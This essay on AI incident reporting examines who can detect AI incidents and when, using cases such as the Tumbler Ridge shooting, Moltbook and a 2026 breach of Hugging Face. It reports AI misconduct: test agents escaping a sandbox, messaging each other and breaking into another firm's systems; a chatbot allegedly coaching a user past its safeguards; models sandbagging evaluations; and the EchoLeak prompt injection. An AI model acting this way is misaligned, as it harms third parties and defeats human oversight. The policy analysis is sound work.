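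Some events happen too quickly for any authority to act in time. In January 2026 security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, which let software use an account. The researchers told the platform, and the exposure ended within hours. An attacker could have been just as fast, and only the platform could have secured the database in time. A report to a regulator might still have warned other platforms with the same weakness.

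"Irreversible" also needs a definition. Gomez and colleagues separate four things that people might be able to do after an incident: stop further harm, regain control of the system, restore its earlier technical state, and restore the society or infrastructure around it. Each has its own deadline. A platform can cancel stolen tokens within hours, but it cannot recall copied email addresses.

Nobody seems to have reliable figures for the left side of the inequality. Cybersecurity teams measure their mean time to detect and respond to an intrusion, and the "breakout time" an intruder needs to spread. Gomez and colleagues cite these measures but leave detection delay out of their own criteria because they consider it a property of the monitoring rather than the incident. That is a fair reason when classifying an incident, but detection delay may be the most important number for testing a rule.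 They also found that there is no data yet on how well each country could respond to an AI incident, so the last term is unknown too.

### What each actor sees

The table below describes a typical incident with a commercial AI agent that runs on its developer's servers. The delays are rough estimates based on which records each actor keeps.

| Actor | Hazard | Triggering event | Harm | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
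| Model developer | Test results and known flaws, often before release | Prompts, outputs and the agent's actions; minutes if a filter flags them, otherwise perhaps never | Little until a complaint, lawsuit or news story; weeks to years | Repeats among its own users; days to months |
| Deployer | The permissions it gave the agent, from the start | What the agent did in the deployer's software; minutes to days | Damage to its own business and customers; hours to weeks | Its own sites only |
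| Agent platform | Weak accounts and settings, if it checks | Actions on the platform by agents from many developers; seconds to days | Damage to accounts and data it hosts; hours to days | Other agents on the same platform; hours to days |
| Cloud provider | Little | Unusual logins, traffic or computing use, seldom the agent's purpose; minutes to days | Failing or misused servers; minutes to days | The same pattern among other customers; days |
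| Victim | Nothing | Usually nothing | At once for an injury or outage, months for stolen data; seldom which model was involved | Nothing |
| Hospital or police | Sometimes a person's history | Nothing unless somebody reports it | The injury or crime within hours; the part AI played only after examining devices, in weeks | Similar cases in the same area; months |
| Intelligence service | A hostile group's plans, if it is watching that group | The group's servers, payments and messages; days to months | Indirect reports; weeks | Links between operations in several countries; months |
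| Journalist | Leaks from staff; months | Leaks and documents; months | Victims' accounts; days to months | Links between separate cases; months |

The companies that run the technology can observe the most about the early stages, and the people who can observe the most about the harm usually cannot name the model. No group can observe every stage. What the developer can observe also depends on how people run the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights and somebody runs a copy on private computers, the developer sees none of the prompts or outputs, and the deployer may have the only logs.

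### Detection asymmetry and the case for mandatory reporting

Detection asymmetry means that one actor sees the triggering event while another sees the harm. A developer cannot tell whether its model's output went on to hurt anyone, and the people who could assess the harm never see the output. Gomez and colleagues argue that, for most types of incident, AI developers hold almost all the early evidence and have the least institutional incentive to report it. They conclude that the law must require developers to report this evidence if they will not do so voluntarily.

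Their own ten incidents do not show that this holds for most types. Going by the paper's descriptions, a developer clearly held the early evidence in four cases:

- a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code;
- the mass production of sexualised images with xAI's Grok;
- psychological harm to users of ChatGPT and other chatbots;
- the Tumbler Ridge school shooting.

In the Moltbook case, the platform had the data. In another case, an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and the paper identifies neither the agent's operator nor its model. The other four cases involve a military targeting system, an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed use of AI, and two Russian influence campaigns. A reporting duty on developers alone would miss much of this, so the argument also supports duties on agent platforms and deployers.

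Companies have a reason not to disclose incidents in which their own product may have hurt somebody, because they could be sued. They do publish some incidents, as Anthropic did when it accused Chinese firms of distilling its models, but in that case Anthropic was the injured party.

If a developer cannot see harm, requiring it to report harm will not help. A reporting duty helps only when something in the developer's own records triggers it, such as how a model behaved or whether an intruder got in.

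### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI was able, at least at first, to gather evidence about the Tumbler Ridge shooter before the attack. In June 2025 its automated review flagged the ChatGPT account of an 18-year-old in British Columbia who had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated calling the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources. Mother Jones (2026) reports that company leaders decided against it and banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself.

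OpenAI also had time to make a report. Between 225 and 254 days passed from the ban to the attack, depending on which day in June the ban took effect. OpenAI had finished detection and assessment by the start of that period, and could have made the report by telephone. The process stopped at assessment because OpenAI's threshold required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as the company told CityNews (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026).

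OpenAI could hardly have determined from chat logs whether the threat was credible. That depends partly on whether the person has weapons and a history of crises, and the police knew more about both. Castanet reports that they had visited the home several times over mental health concerns. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* adds that officers had temporarily removed firearms. Other companies held further information. The shooter had made a simulation of a massacre in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, and she had a YouTube channel. Both companies removed her accounts after the attack, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). Each sign was weak by itself, and the police could have combined them only if the companies had reported what they had.

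OpenAI has since accepted part of this point. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence in a chat. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police. She wrote that the company worked with outside experts on these criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the attack. If so, reviewing accounts closed under the old criteria might have caught this one. She does not mention such a review in the letter.

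The ban also caused OpenAI to lose track of the user. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning offenders missed. The company found it only after the police had released her name, O'Leary wrote. Banning a user without telling anyone can therefore leave the company knowing less about a dangerous person than before.

OpenAI's reasons for setting a high threshold for police referrals deserve weight. It told reporters that unannounced police visits can distress a young person and their family, and that referrals raise privacy concerns. These concerns are stronger because attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom will attack somebody in the coming year. If reviewers flag nine of those ten and wrongly flag one in every 10,000 other users, the police receive about 10,000 reports, of which only nine identify a future attacker. Visiting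 every reported user's home would harm many innocent people, and the police might stop taking the reports seriously.

This objection applies mainly to reports that name a person. A company could tell a regulator how many accounts it had closed for violent content, and how many had come close to its threshold, without identifying anyone. Such a report would not have stopped this attack, but an outsider could have questioned the threshold months earlier. British Columbia goes further, asserting in its lawsuit against OpenAI that a single call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). A call might have prevented it, but the police already knew of the shooter's mental health crises, and nobody can say what they would have done with one more warning.

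No AI reporting law would have required that warning. In June 2025, neither SB 53 nor the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models applied yet, and nobody had been hurt.

After the attack, outsiders struggled to see the chats. In February 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and for records of the shooter's interactions with its products. The commissioner's office says OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the material, and OpenAI then asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The province's attorney general also said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with her government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). OpenAI did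 give police information after the shooting, so some officials have seen part of the record.

The missing chats bear on what kind of incident this was. The ten-incident test discards the case on the ground that AI was "a potential detection channel, not in the causal chain", which fitted the public evidence in April 2026. In September, however, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised the shooter to present violent questions as fiction to get round its safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the Mother Jones article does not describe its sources. A second article, published on 19 November, alleges that the chatbot praised an ammunition device the shooter had 3D-printed and advised her on improving it, according to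 CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI had not responded to the second set when CityNews published.

If the chats are genuine and contributed to the attack, the test's result may change. The case would pass the framework's first criterion, which is whether AI was a cause, and eight deaths would plausibly reach the top two of its five severity levels. Under the detailed text of the severity criterion, a case at those levels should be escalated. But the paper's summary of the framework also requires that the harm spread across borders, which one attack in one town does not show. Gomez and colleagues would have to decide which version applies. Someone would also have to establish the facts. The province argued in November that the chat logs and internal review records are in the United States, according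 to Capriel (2026), in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*. OpenAI is best placed to show whether its product helped cause the deaths, but it is also defending the lawsuit.

### The records an investigation needs

An AI agent leaves a more complicated record than a chatbot because it uses other software and acts on what it finds there. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask for it.

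| Record | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing about users | Every input and output of the model and the software around it, including its written reasoning, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
| System documentation | Exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, links to public documents | Training and evaluation records and a log of changes between versions; in severe cases, access to the model itself |
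| Tool information | Which tools the agent had, their versions, what they allowed it to do | What it tried to do with them, what they returned, how it got access, errors, and their state before and after |

The EchoLeak vulnerability is an example of what outsiders cannot learn without these records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. But the public advisories do not show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or recognized the difference and carried them out anyway. Investigators would need the logs and reasoning traces to find out, and the record of changes to judge whether the fix was adequate. However, Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written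 reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions.

Some of the evidence is unavailable to the developer. If an agent works in the user's own browser, the user knows which accounts and permissions it had. The developer may have only screenshots, which would not show that someone had agreed to a data policy in an earlier session.

Records also get deleted, so an actor that could settle a question on day 10 may be unable to on day 40. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. The logs therefore last longest for events that the company has already noticed. If nobody flags an event and the harm takes two months to appear,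 the ordinary logs are gone before anyone asks for them. OpenAI still had information to give the police eight months after it banned the Tumbler Ridge account, but its system had flagged that account at the time.

An investigation is possible only if the company keeps its logs for longer than it takes for the harm to surface and for someone to request them. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that companies extend when an investigation begins. The period would be longer from the outset where incidents are more likely or could be more serious, for instance when an agent can spend a user's money or reads material about weapons. They would also restrict who qualifies for zero retention.

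Keeping logs longer increases the risk that the personal and confidential information in them will be stolen or demanded by a government. Companies are also unsure what liability they take on by documenting an incident, and Ezell and colleagues think this uncertainty discourages full reporting. A rule that preserves logs only for risky uses and limits who may read them seems a better compromise than keeping every conversation for years.

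### Sharing data between developers

Even a developer with perfect records cannot use some triggers. If the same dangerous behaviour appears in models from three companies, each may see only a few odd cases, and none may see the trend. Gomez and colleagues conclude that a single company can reliably match incidents only when they share a technical cause, such as a faulty model version. Only a central body with data from all the companies involved can recognise the same behaviour in different models, the same pattern of use on different services, or one group using several companies' models in a single operation.

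They recommend that policymakers separate the triggers that a single developer can assess from those that need a wider view. For each trigger that needs a wider view, policymakers would specify what data companies must share, in how much detail, for what purpose and how quickly. Meanwhile, developers could exchange counts of incidents by category, trends over time and the capabilities involved, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, without sharing conversations or details of their models.

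Counts of this kind can reveal a trend, but they don't identify individual users, so another chatbot company could not have learned from them that OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge user. Companies would have to share users' identities to know this, and a wrongly flagged user might then lose access to every major service without knowing why. OpenAI also failed to recognise the Tumbler Ridge user when she returned to its own service, so companies could reduce the risk from banned users by improving their own detection before they start sharing identities.

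### Two influence campaigns

Better sharing between developers would have done little against two Russian campaigns in the ten-incident test. In the first, according to Gomez and colleagues, Russian military intelligence funded operations that used generative AI to produce fake news articles and images in bulk. It distributed them through Doppelgänger, a network of sites that impersonate real news outlets. In the second, more than 280 websites known as the Pravda network published Kremlin-aligned disinformation for AI companies to collect as training data. An audit by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time.

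Intelligence analysts, investigative journalists and media auditors uncovered the campaigns. Gomez and colleagues write that the AI systems' records contained no sign of the campaigns, and that even perfect visibility across developers would not have revealed the pattern.

Developers may have held relevant data, even though they probably could not have recognized the pattern on their own. If the Doppelgänger operators used a commercial model, its developer had their prompts and the articles it produced. But a request for a news story about energy prices looks much the same whether it comes from a newspaper or a military agency, so the developer might not have been able to tell what the articles were for. In the Pravda case, any company whose chatbot had learned from the network's pages must have collected them at some point and could have counted how many came from each site. It still needed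 somebody outside the company to explain that the sites belonged to one operation.

The resulting harm was easier to observe than the campaign. Anyone can question a public chatbot, so NewsGuard did not need company logs. The developers could have run the same test once they knew which false claims to ask about. The audit's 33% figure comes from questions about claims the auditors already knew to be false, so it does not measure how often ordinary users received disinformation.

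Both campaigns led to escalation in the test, but only because the analysts started from evidence that outsiders had already assembled. Neither the EU nor California requires intelligence services or journalists to report AI incidents, and an intelligence service may stay silent to protect its sources. The monitoring duties in the EU's Code of Practice partly fill this gap, because an audit like NewsGuard's should reach any signatory whose chatbot it tested. The signatory would then have to decide whether a chatbot that repeats propaganda has caused one of the four harms in the Act's definition. The most likely of these is a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, which is also the hardest to establish from a company's own data.

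## Triggers that do not wait for confirmed harm

A developer that cannot see harm can often see the events that come before it, so a reporting rule need not wait for confirmed harm. Rules can use three kinds of trigger. A *confirmed-harm trigger* requires a report once somebody has suffered an injury or a loss. A *precursor trigger* requires one once a specified dangerous event has happened, such as someone copying a model's weights, whether or not harm has followed. A *near-miss trigger* requires one after a near miss.

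A precursor is an event that may still lead to harm, such as the theft of a model, so reporting it gives the authorities a chance to prevent that harm. In a near miss, the harm has already been averted, as when a permission check stops an agent from deleting a database. Reporting it mainly helps other companies that run the same agent. In the framework that Gomez and colleagues propose, a precursor on a short list triggers immediate escalation. A near miss leads at most to an "alert", which warns other countries or developers without mobilising an international response.

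Most current reporting duties apply only after harm has occurred. The main exceptions are the EU Code of Practice's rule that cybersecurity breaches be reported within five days and the provision in California's SB 53 on models that deceive their developers. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), New York will also have the deception trigger because the amended RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the New York law tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

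Near misses have no mandatory reporting channel of their own. The Code asks signatories for near-miss information, but Gomez and colleagues found that this information is included in reports of serious incidents, either in updates every four weeks or in a final report up to 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The AI Office could learn of a near miss sooner from a company's updates to its safety framework or model report, but only if the company judges the near miss important enough.

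### When the harm never reaches the developer

In November 2025, authorities in India disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and it is unknown whether he used AI. If he had asked a chatbot for help and received expert advice, the developer would have had a record of the conversation without knowing whether he ever made the poison. The police would have known about the poison, but might not have known that he had used a chatbot.

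A confirmed-harm trigger would never have required the developer to report, because the police prevented the harm. The regulator would therefore have known less about a dangerous model, even though that model could have been giving the same advice to other people.

Gomez and colleagues include the ricin plot among the ten incidents in their walkthrough, but discard it in its basic form because nothing tied it to AI. They still write that it "retrospectively validated" the reasoning for triggers that act before harm, since AI's part in such a plot is so hard to establish afterwards. That claims too much, because a plot with no known AI involvement cannot show that an early trigger would have worked. It can illustrate the difficulty of attribution, but the case for early triggers still depends mainly on argument.

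### The argument premise by premise

Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify escalating an incident without confirmed harm:

1. The window for intervening is narrow.
2. Without action, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable.
3. No single actor can see both the risk pathway and the harm.

They name three qualifying events: a model has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken a frontier model's weights and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained; or an AI system or network of agents is evading its developer's control.

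**The window.** Reporting and response have to fit inside the window, as with any trigger. An early trigger is needed only if the window also closes before anyone can confirm harm:

time to report and respond < window for action < time until harm is confirmed

If the window stays open longer than that, the authorities have time to wait for confirmation. In the weight-theft example, the developer notices the copying on day 12 and the thief first uses the model on day 40. A report on day 17, the Code's deadline, leaves 23 days to investigate before that first use. If the thief had first used the model on day 13, the same report could have protected only later victims.

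Nobody has a record of stolen frontier models from which to calculate the probability that a theft leads to disaster. A developer can instead test in advance what its model could do for an attacker with the safeguards removed. The framework uses this approach for theft, where the question is whether the model's "unmitigated capabilities" would significantly increase the risk of misuse. But the probability also depends on who took the model and why, which the developer seldom knows. Gomez and colleagues also cite research in which models deliberately underperformed during evaluations, so the tests can understate the danger.

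Gomez and colleagues use an idea from environmental economics to handle this uncertainty when an incident is first classified. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when an action may do irreversible damage and its consequences are uncertain, its expected net benefit is lower than it seems, because the action removes the chance to choose differently once more is known. Economists call the value of keeping that chance *quasi-option value*. Gomez and colleagues define D as the fraction of the state before the incident that nobody can recover, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). The first decision uses D_ceiling, the highest value consistent with the first report, and assessors revise it as evidence comes in.

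On day 12 of the theft, for example, the developer may not know whether the thief has a working copy or a few useless fragments. D would be close to 0 for fragments but could be 1 for a working copy that nobody can recall. D_ceiling is therefore 1, and the authorities would treat the theft as irreversible until forensic work showed otherwise.

This is a sensible way to avoid dismissing a serious event too early, but D_ceiling measures how permanent the harm might be, not how likely it is. The worst case is still possible on the first day of many security breaches, so a rule that relied on D_ceiling alone would escalate far too many of them.

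"Highly probable" is also a stronger condition than the argument needs. Even if most thieves of a model wanted to copy a competitor's product or use it cheaply, a 2% chance of a mass-casualty attack would still justify a report, because the loss would be so large. Weakening the second premise in this way makes it much easier to defend for weight theft, but it also covers many more events. Gomez and colleagues suggest for future work that the required evidence could vary with how reversible the harm is and how far it could spread, which would be better than one standard for everything.

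Their example, the Tumbler Ridge shooting, shows how much depends on this premise. OpenAI's requirement of a credible and imminent risk was already a precursor trigger with a high threshold. A rule that did not require confirmed harm would have changed nothing by itself, because OpenAI would still have had to decide how much risk was enough.

**Who can see the pathway.** The third premise has the most support. Sidhu and colleagues reach the same conclusion and cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure covers faults in running services, not missed harm to the public, but it suggests that companies' automatic monitoring has large gaps even in services they operate themselves.

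But divided visibility alone is not a reason to choose a precursor trigger, because a legislator could instead require hospitals and platforms to report what they see and have a regulator combine the reports. That would help with harms that build up slowly, but it would still be too late for a single catastrophic attack. A precursor trigger can also be useful when visibility is not divided. If a model escaped control inside its developer's own data centre and began damaging systems there, the developer might see the whole sequence, but the authorities would still want to know at once because the model might get out.

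The list also omits the premise that somebody must be able to do something useful with the report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a reporting mandate does not create the capacity to respond. In the theft example, an early report does little good unless the office that receives it can reach investigators and likely targets within those 23 days.

### The precedent from public health

The International Health Regulations are the closest model for a list of events that always require notification. The World Health Assembly adopted them in 2005, and they now bind 196 states. According to Gomez and colleagues, the regulations offer two routes to notifying the World Health Organization (WHO).

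A state must notify the WHO of smallpox, polio caused by a wild-type virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS without first judging how serious the event is. For other events, a national office answers four questions, and two "yes" answers make notification compulsory. The state then has 24 hours to notify the WHO. It does not need to have confirmed the cause, since it is enough that the event is "caused by or associated with" a listed disease or a new pathogen.

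Nobody has adapted these questions for AI in law, but they can be tried on the stolen model as it stood on day 12.

| Question for a health event | Counterpart for the stolen model | Answer on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it serious? | Has the theft done serious harm? | Not yet |
| Is it unusual? | Is the theft of a frontier model out of the ordinary? | Yes |
| Could it spread internationally? | Could copies, or attacks that use them, cross borders? | Yes |
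| Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? | Could governments restrict the model or its use? | Possibly |

Two answers are a clear "yes", so the developer would have to notify by day 13, although nobody has been harmed. But almost any new kind of AI security failure would get a "yes" on the same two questions, because software crosses borders by default and most serious failures in a young field are unusual. An AI version would have to ask about spread more strictly, for instance by asking whether containing the event requires action in another country.

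The list of four diseases suggests a better answer to the problem of probability. An official who finds smallpox does not have to estimate the chance of an epidemic, because governments made that judgement when they wrote the list. Legislators could likewise make the theft of a sufficiently capable model always reportable, so that a company's lawyers would not have to estimate the odds of catastrophe during an emergency.

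Such a list works only if people can recognise the events on it. A laboratory can test for smallpox, and a developer can often establish that somebody copied its model's weights, but whether help with a weapon was "expert-level" is a matter of judgement. The loss-of-control trigger is also worded too broadly. Gomez and colleagues' detailed criterion is whether the developer lacks "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" a system. A company that publishes a model's weights never has that ability over copies running on other people's computers, so the criterion, read literally, would require immediate escalation for every such release. Their summary refers more narrowly to a system *evading* control, and a rule should follow that wording.

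The health regulations are good evidence for acting on the type of event before its full extent is known, but weaker evidence for acting before anyone is hurt. They require notification before an epidemic, but usually after someone is already ill, as with a smallpox patient. Industrial safety offers a closer precedent for events without any harm. The EU's Seveso III Directive, which governs plants that handle dangerous substances, covers near misses as well as accidents. The quantity of a substance on site triggers the directive's duties, before anything has gone wrong.

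### Aviation and the no-blame principle

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from near misses. Annex 13 to the international civil aviation rules sets out how states investigate accidents and incidents. The investigations aim to prevent further accidents and incidents, and the annex states, "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Annex 19 adds mandatory and voluntary reporting systems. Gomez and colleagues consider the no-blame principle essential to getting enough reports for near-miss data to be statistically useful.

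The American Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) applies a similar idea to individual reporters. According to Wei and Heim, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, delegated the system to NASA, which does not regulate them. The reports contain no identifying details, and with certain exceptions the regulator cannot use them to punish anyone. The system began in 1975 and had received more than two million reports by 2023, an average of about 42,000 a year. Some contained safety information that no other source had provided.

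*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also points to aviation's limited immunity from enforcement as a way to encourage voluntary reports. It names the National Transportation Safety Board as the body that runs the reporting systems, but NASA runs ASRS. The difference matters to anyone copying the design, because ASRS collects confidential reports while the Board investigates particular accidents.

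Copying ASRS's design does not guarantee success. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 American railway companies took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. A promise not to punish reporters may be necessary, but it was not enough when companies saw little benefit.

AI looks more like rail than aviation in some respects. Wei and Heim note that competing developers are reluctant to share technical details, and that some of the aviation regulator's other voluntary programmes work through labour unions, which are rare in the AI industry. Harm from general-purpose AI also involves many more industries. Fear of reprisal can persist even when reports are anonymous. An engineer who describes an unusual failure in an unreleased model may be easy to identify because few people worked on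 it.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss surveillance for AI comparable to that of older high-risk industries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses countries' AI governance, includes among its criteria whether incident reporting explicitly covers near misses or precursors of major risks, a sign that governments will face more pressure to create such surveillance.

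### How common near misses are

Wei and Heim argue that near misses should be reported because they greatly outnumber harms. Their two supporting figures both come from healthcare, one of the nine industries they cover. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues (2016), less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. That is more than 80 harmless reports for every report of major harm. Shojania and colleagues (2001) wrote that near misses may occur up to 300 times as often as harm events.

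Neither number is a reliable basis for predicting AI reports. The hospital percentages describe what staff reported, which may differ from what happened if staff were more likely to report injuries than close calls. The figure of 300 is an upper limit, not an average. Wei and Heim say only that near misses would be similarly valuable if AI incidents follow proportions like those in healthcare or other industries.

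Repeated failures are a more basic obstacle to transferring the ratios. A near miss in a hospital usually concerns one patient, but a single fault in a chatbot can produce the same dangerous answer thousands of times, and a filter can block each one. That is one near miss or thousands, depending on the counting rule, so an analyst could obtain almost any ratio by choosing the rule. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an open problem.

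The point probably transfers, since most dangerous actions by AI agents presumably do not end in serious harm. But near misses help prevent disasters only if the two share causes. A developer would learn little about how somebody might steal its model weights from thousands of blocked requests for insults, but might learn much more from an agent repeatedly testing which permissions it has. Gomez and colleagues say such probing may be the most important early warning of a loss of control, even though it produces no harm for a database to record.

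### The Moltbook exposure

The exposed database at Moltbook shows how hard it is to classify a near miss. In *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz, the security firm whose researchers found the database, reports that a configuration error gave full read and write access to all of the platform's data, including private messages between agents. Fortune (2026) reports that anyone on the internet could access the data without logging in to Moltbook.

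According to Wiz, as quoted in TechRadar's *AI agent social media network Moltbook is a security disaster*, the exposed database key was dangerous because of how Moltbook had configured the system behind it. The database software is designed to work with some public keys, so an exposed key is not in itself a failure. Wiz helped Moltbook fix the vulnerability and deleted the data it had accessed.

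The three kinds of trigger give different results:

- **Confirmed harm.** Gomez and colleagues put the realised harm at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, too low for escalation on severity.
- **Precursor.** None of their three events had occurred. Nobody had stolen model weights or provided help with a weapon, and the platform could still shut down access.
- **Near miss.** A malicious intruder could have caused harm at level 4 or 5, by their estimate, because some of the agent accounts had permission to handle money. Other platforms might have the same weakness, so the case led to an alert.

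The near-miss result is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about something that did not happen. The 1.5 million tokens overstate the number of potential victims, because Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind the agents, an average of 88 agents each. The possible loss depended on how many of those people had given an agent access to something valuable, a number that a first report would probably not include.

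It is also uncertain whether Moltbook was purely a near miss, because the researchers' account of what they did with the data cannot show that nobody else had found the open database before them. A rule that classified the event as harmless because the known visitors were honest would reward luck in who found the database.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that an event averted by a working safeguard differs from one averted by chance, but their framework does not yet separate the two. Separating them would improve it, because a permission check that stops an agent gives the company some evidence that its protection works. At Moltbook, no safeguard stopped anyone, and users were safe only because researchers found the problem first and acted responsibly. A near-miss rule could give priority to events in which the last safeguard failed or did not exist.

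They also ask whether responsible disclosure should make a response less urgent without changing the assessment of systemic risk. It should, because once Moltbook had closed its database, nobody needed an emergency response, but other platforms still needed a warning. The timing of that warning matters because details of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that security reports need more information about the attacker than safety reports do. A report on Moltbook needed parts of both, covering how somebody could get in and what the agents could then do to people outside the platform.

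### How broad the triggers should be

Extending mandatory reporting to events without harm has drawbacks. Wei and Heim independently support the Frontier Model Forum's concern about a flood of reports, warning that low thresholds can overwhelm a system and that reports of flaws may turn out to be mostly product complaints. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar burden inside companies, where people must sort through large numbers of automatic alerts.

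The concern is stronger for some triggers than for others. A short list of precursors should produce few reports, since thefts of frontier models are presumably rare, but near misses could produce many. The framework limits them by calling for an alert only if the averted harm would have been severe or catastrophic and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. An established system such as ASRS can receive tens of thousands of human-written reports a year. If AI companies forwarded every automatic alert, the volume could be far greater, so a near-miss rule would have to let them group repeated events.

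The Forum also objects that companies will interpret open-ended definitions differently, which makes their reports hard to compare. It is right about vagueness, but a rule's breadth does not determine how precise it is. For example, "any unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights" covers more events than a rule requiring a death, and a company can apply it more easily than SB 53's test of "materially increased catastrophic risk".

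Narrow wording can also create loopholes. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of American laws that require companies to disclose data breaches. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Wei and Heim also describe how American car manufacturers exploited unclear rules on which documents about safety defects they had to hand over. One manufacturer denied that certain problems concerned safety and later recalled its vehicles for them.

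The objections about legal exposure and candour are related. A company that reports a near miss creates a document that a regulator or claimant might later use against it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will share less with one another if voluntary exchanges can trigger a reporting duty. That is plausible, and experience with ASRS suggests that protection from punishment encourages frank reports. Wei and Heim find a consensus in the literature that reporting one's own near misses should carry no penalty.

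This is a reason to protect reporters, but not to have every near miss reported only through the industry's own channel. The Forum says its first year of sharing brought concrete improvements in safety and security at member companies, but its brief gives no examples or numbers that an outsider could check. A confidential channel run by a body that cannot impose fines could offer similar protection and also inform the government.

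A mandatory duty to report precursors, such as the theft of a dangerous model, is justified, with penalties for concealment, provided that the list of precursors stays short and specific. If companies could choose whether to report them, the authorities might hear nothing during the only weeks in which they could act. It is harder to decide whether reporting severe near misses should be mandatory. A report of the Moltbook exposure could have helped other platforms quickly, which favours a duty, but a platform that expects to be sued may stop inviting researchers to look for flaws. A reasonable compromise would require the report and limit its use as evidence against the company, except in cases of deliberate concealment or gross negligence. Aviation's protections also have exceptions, and legislators would have to decide how broad to make those for AI before the first case arrived.

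## The AI agent breaches of 2026 traced against the reporting rules

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems or used live websites in ways nobody intended. An analyst can use these cases to run a walkthrough on real dates, whereas the result in the weight-theft example depended heavily on the day the developer was assumed to notice the theft.

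### Hugging Face: who knew what, and when

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models and datasets. They took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had meant to keep them in a *sandbox*, a test environment cut off from the internet. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

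The authorities had good reason to want early notice. Agents that escape from one test may escape from the next, and other companies also use the server software whose flaws the agents exploited.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, investigated separately, but according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they covered only 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI had responded. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew in May.

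| Date | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, one team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing | None in California; doubtful in the EU |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents using a shared software server to move through the network; they let the test continue | Nothing | None in California; doubtful in the EU |
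| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of that server | Nothing | Arguably a report by 10 July under the EU's Code of Practice |
| 11–17 July | Somebody had attacked Hugging Face, as the victim announced on 16 July | An autonomous agent system had broken in, model unknown | No AI rule binds the victim, and OpenAI did not know of its own role |
| 20 July | Its own agents were probably responsible | The same, from OpenAI | Under the Code, a report by 25 July; disputed under SB 53 |
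| 26 August | Detailed findings, now published | The published findings | New evidence on SB 53's deception branch |

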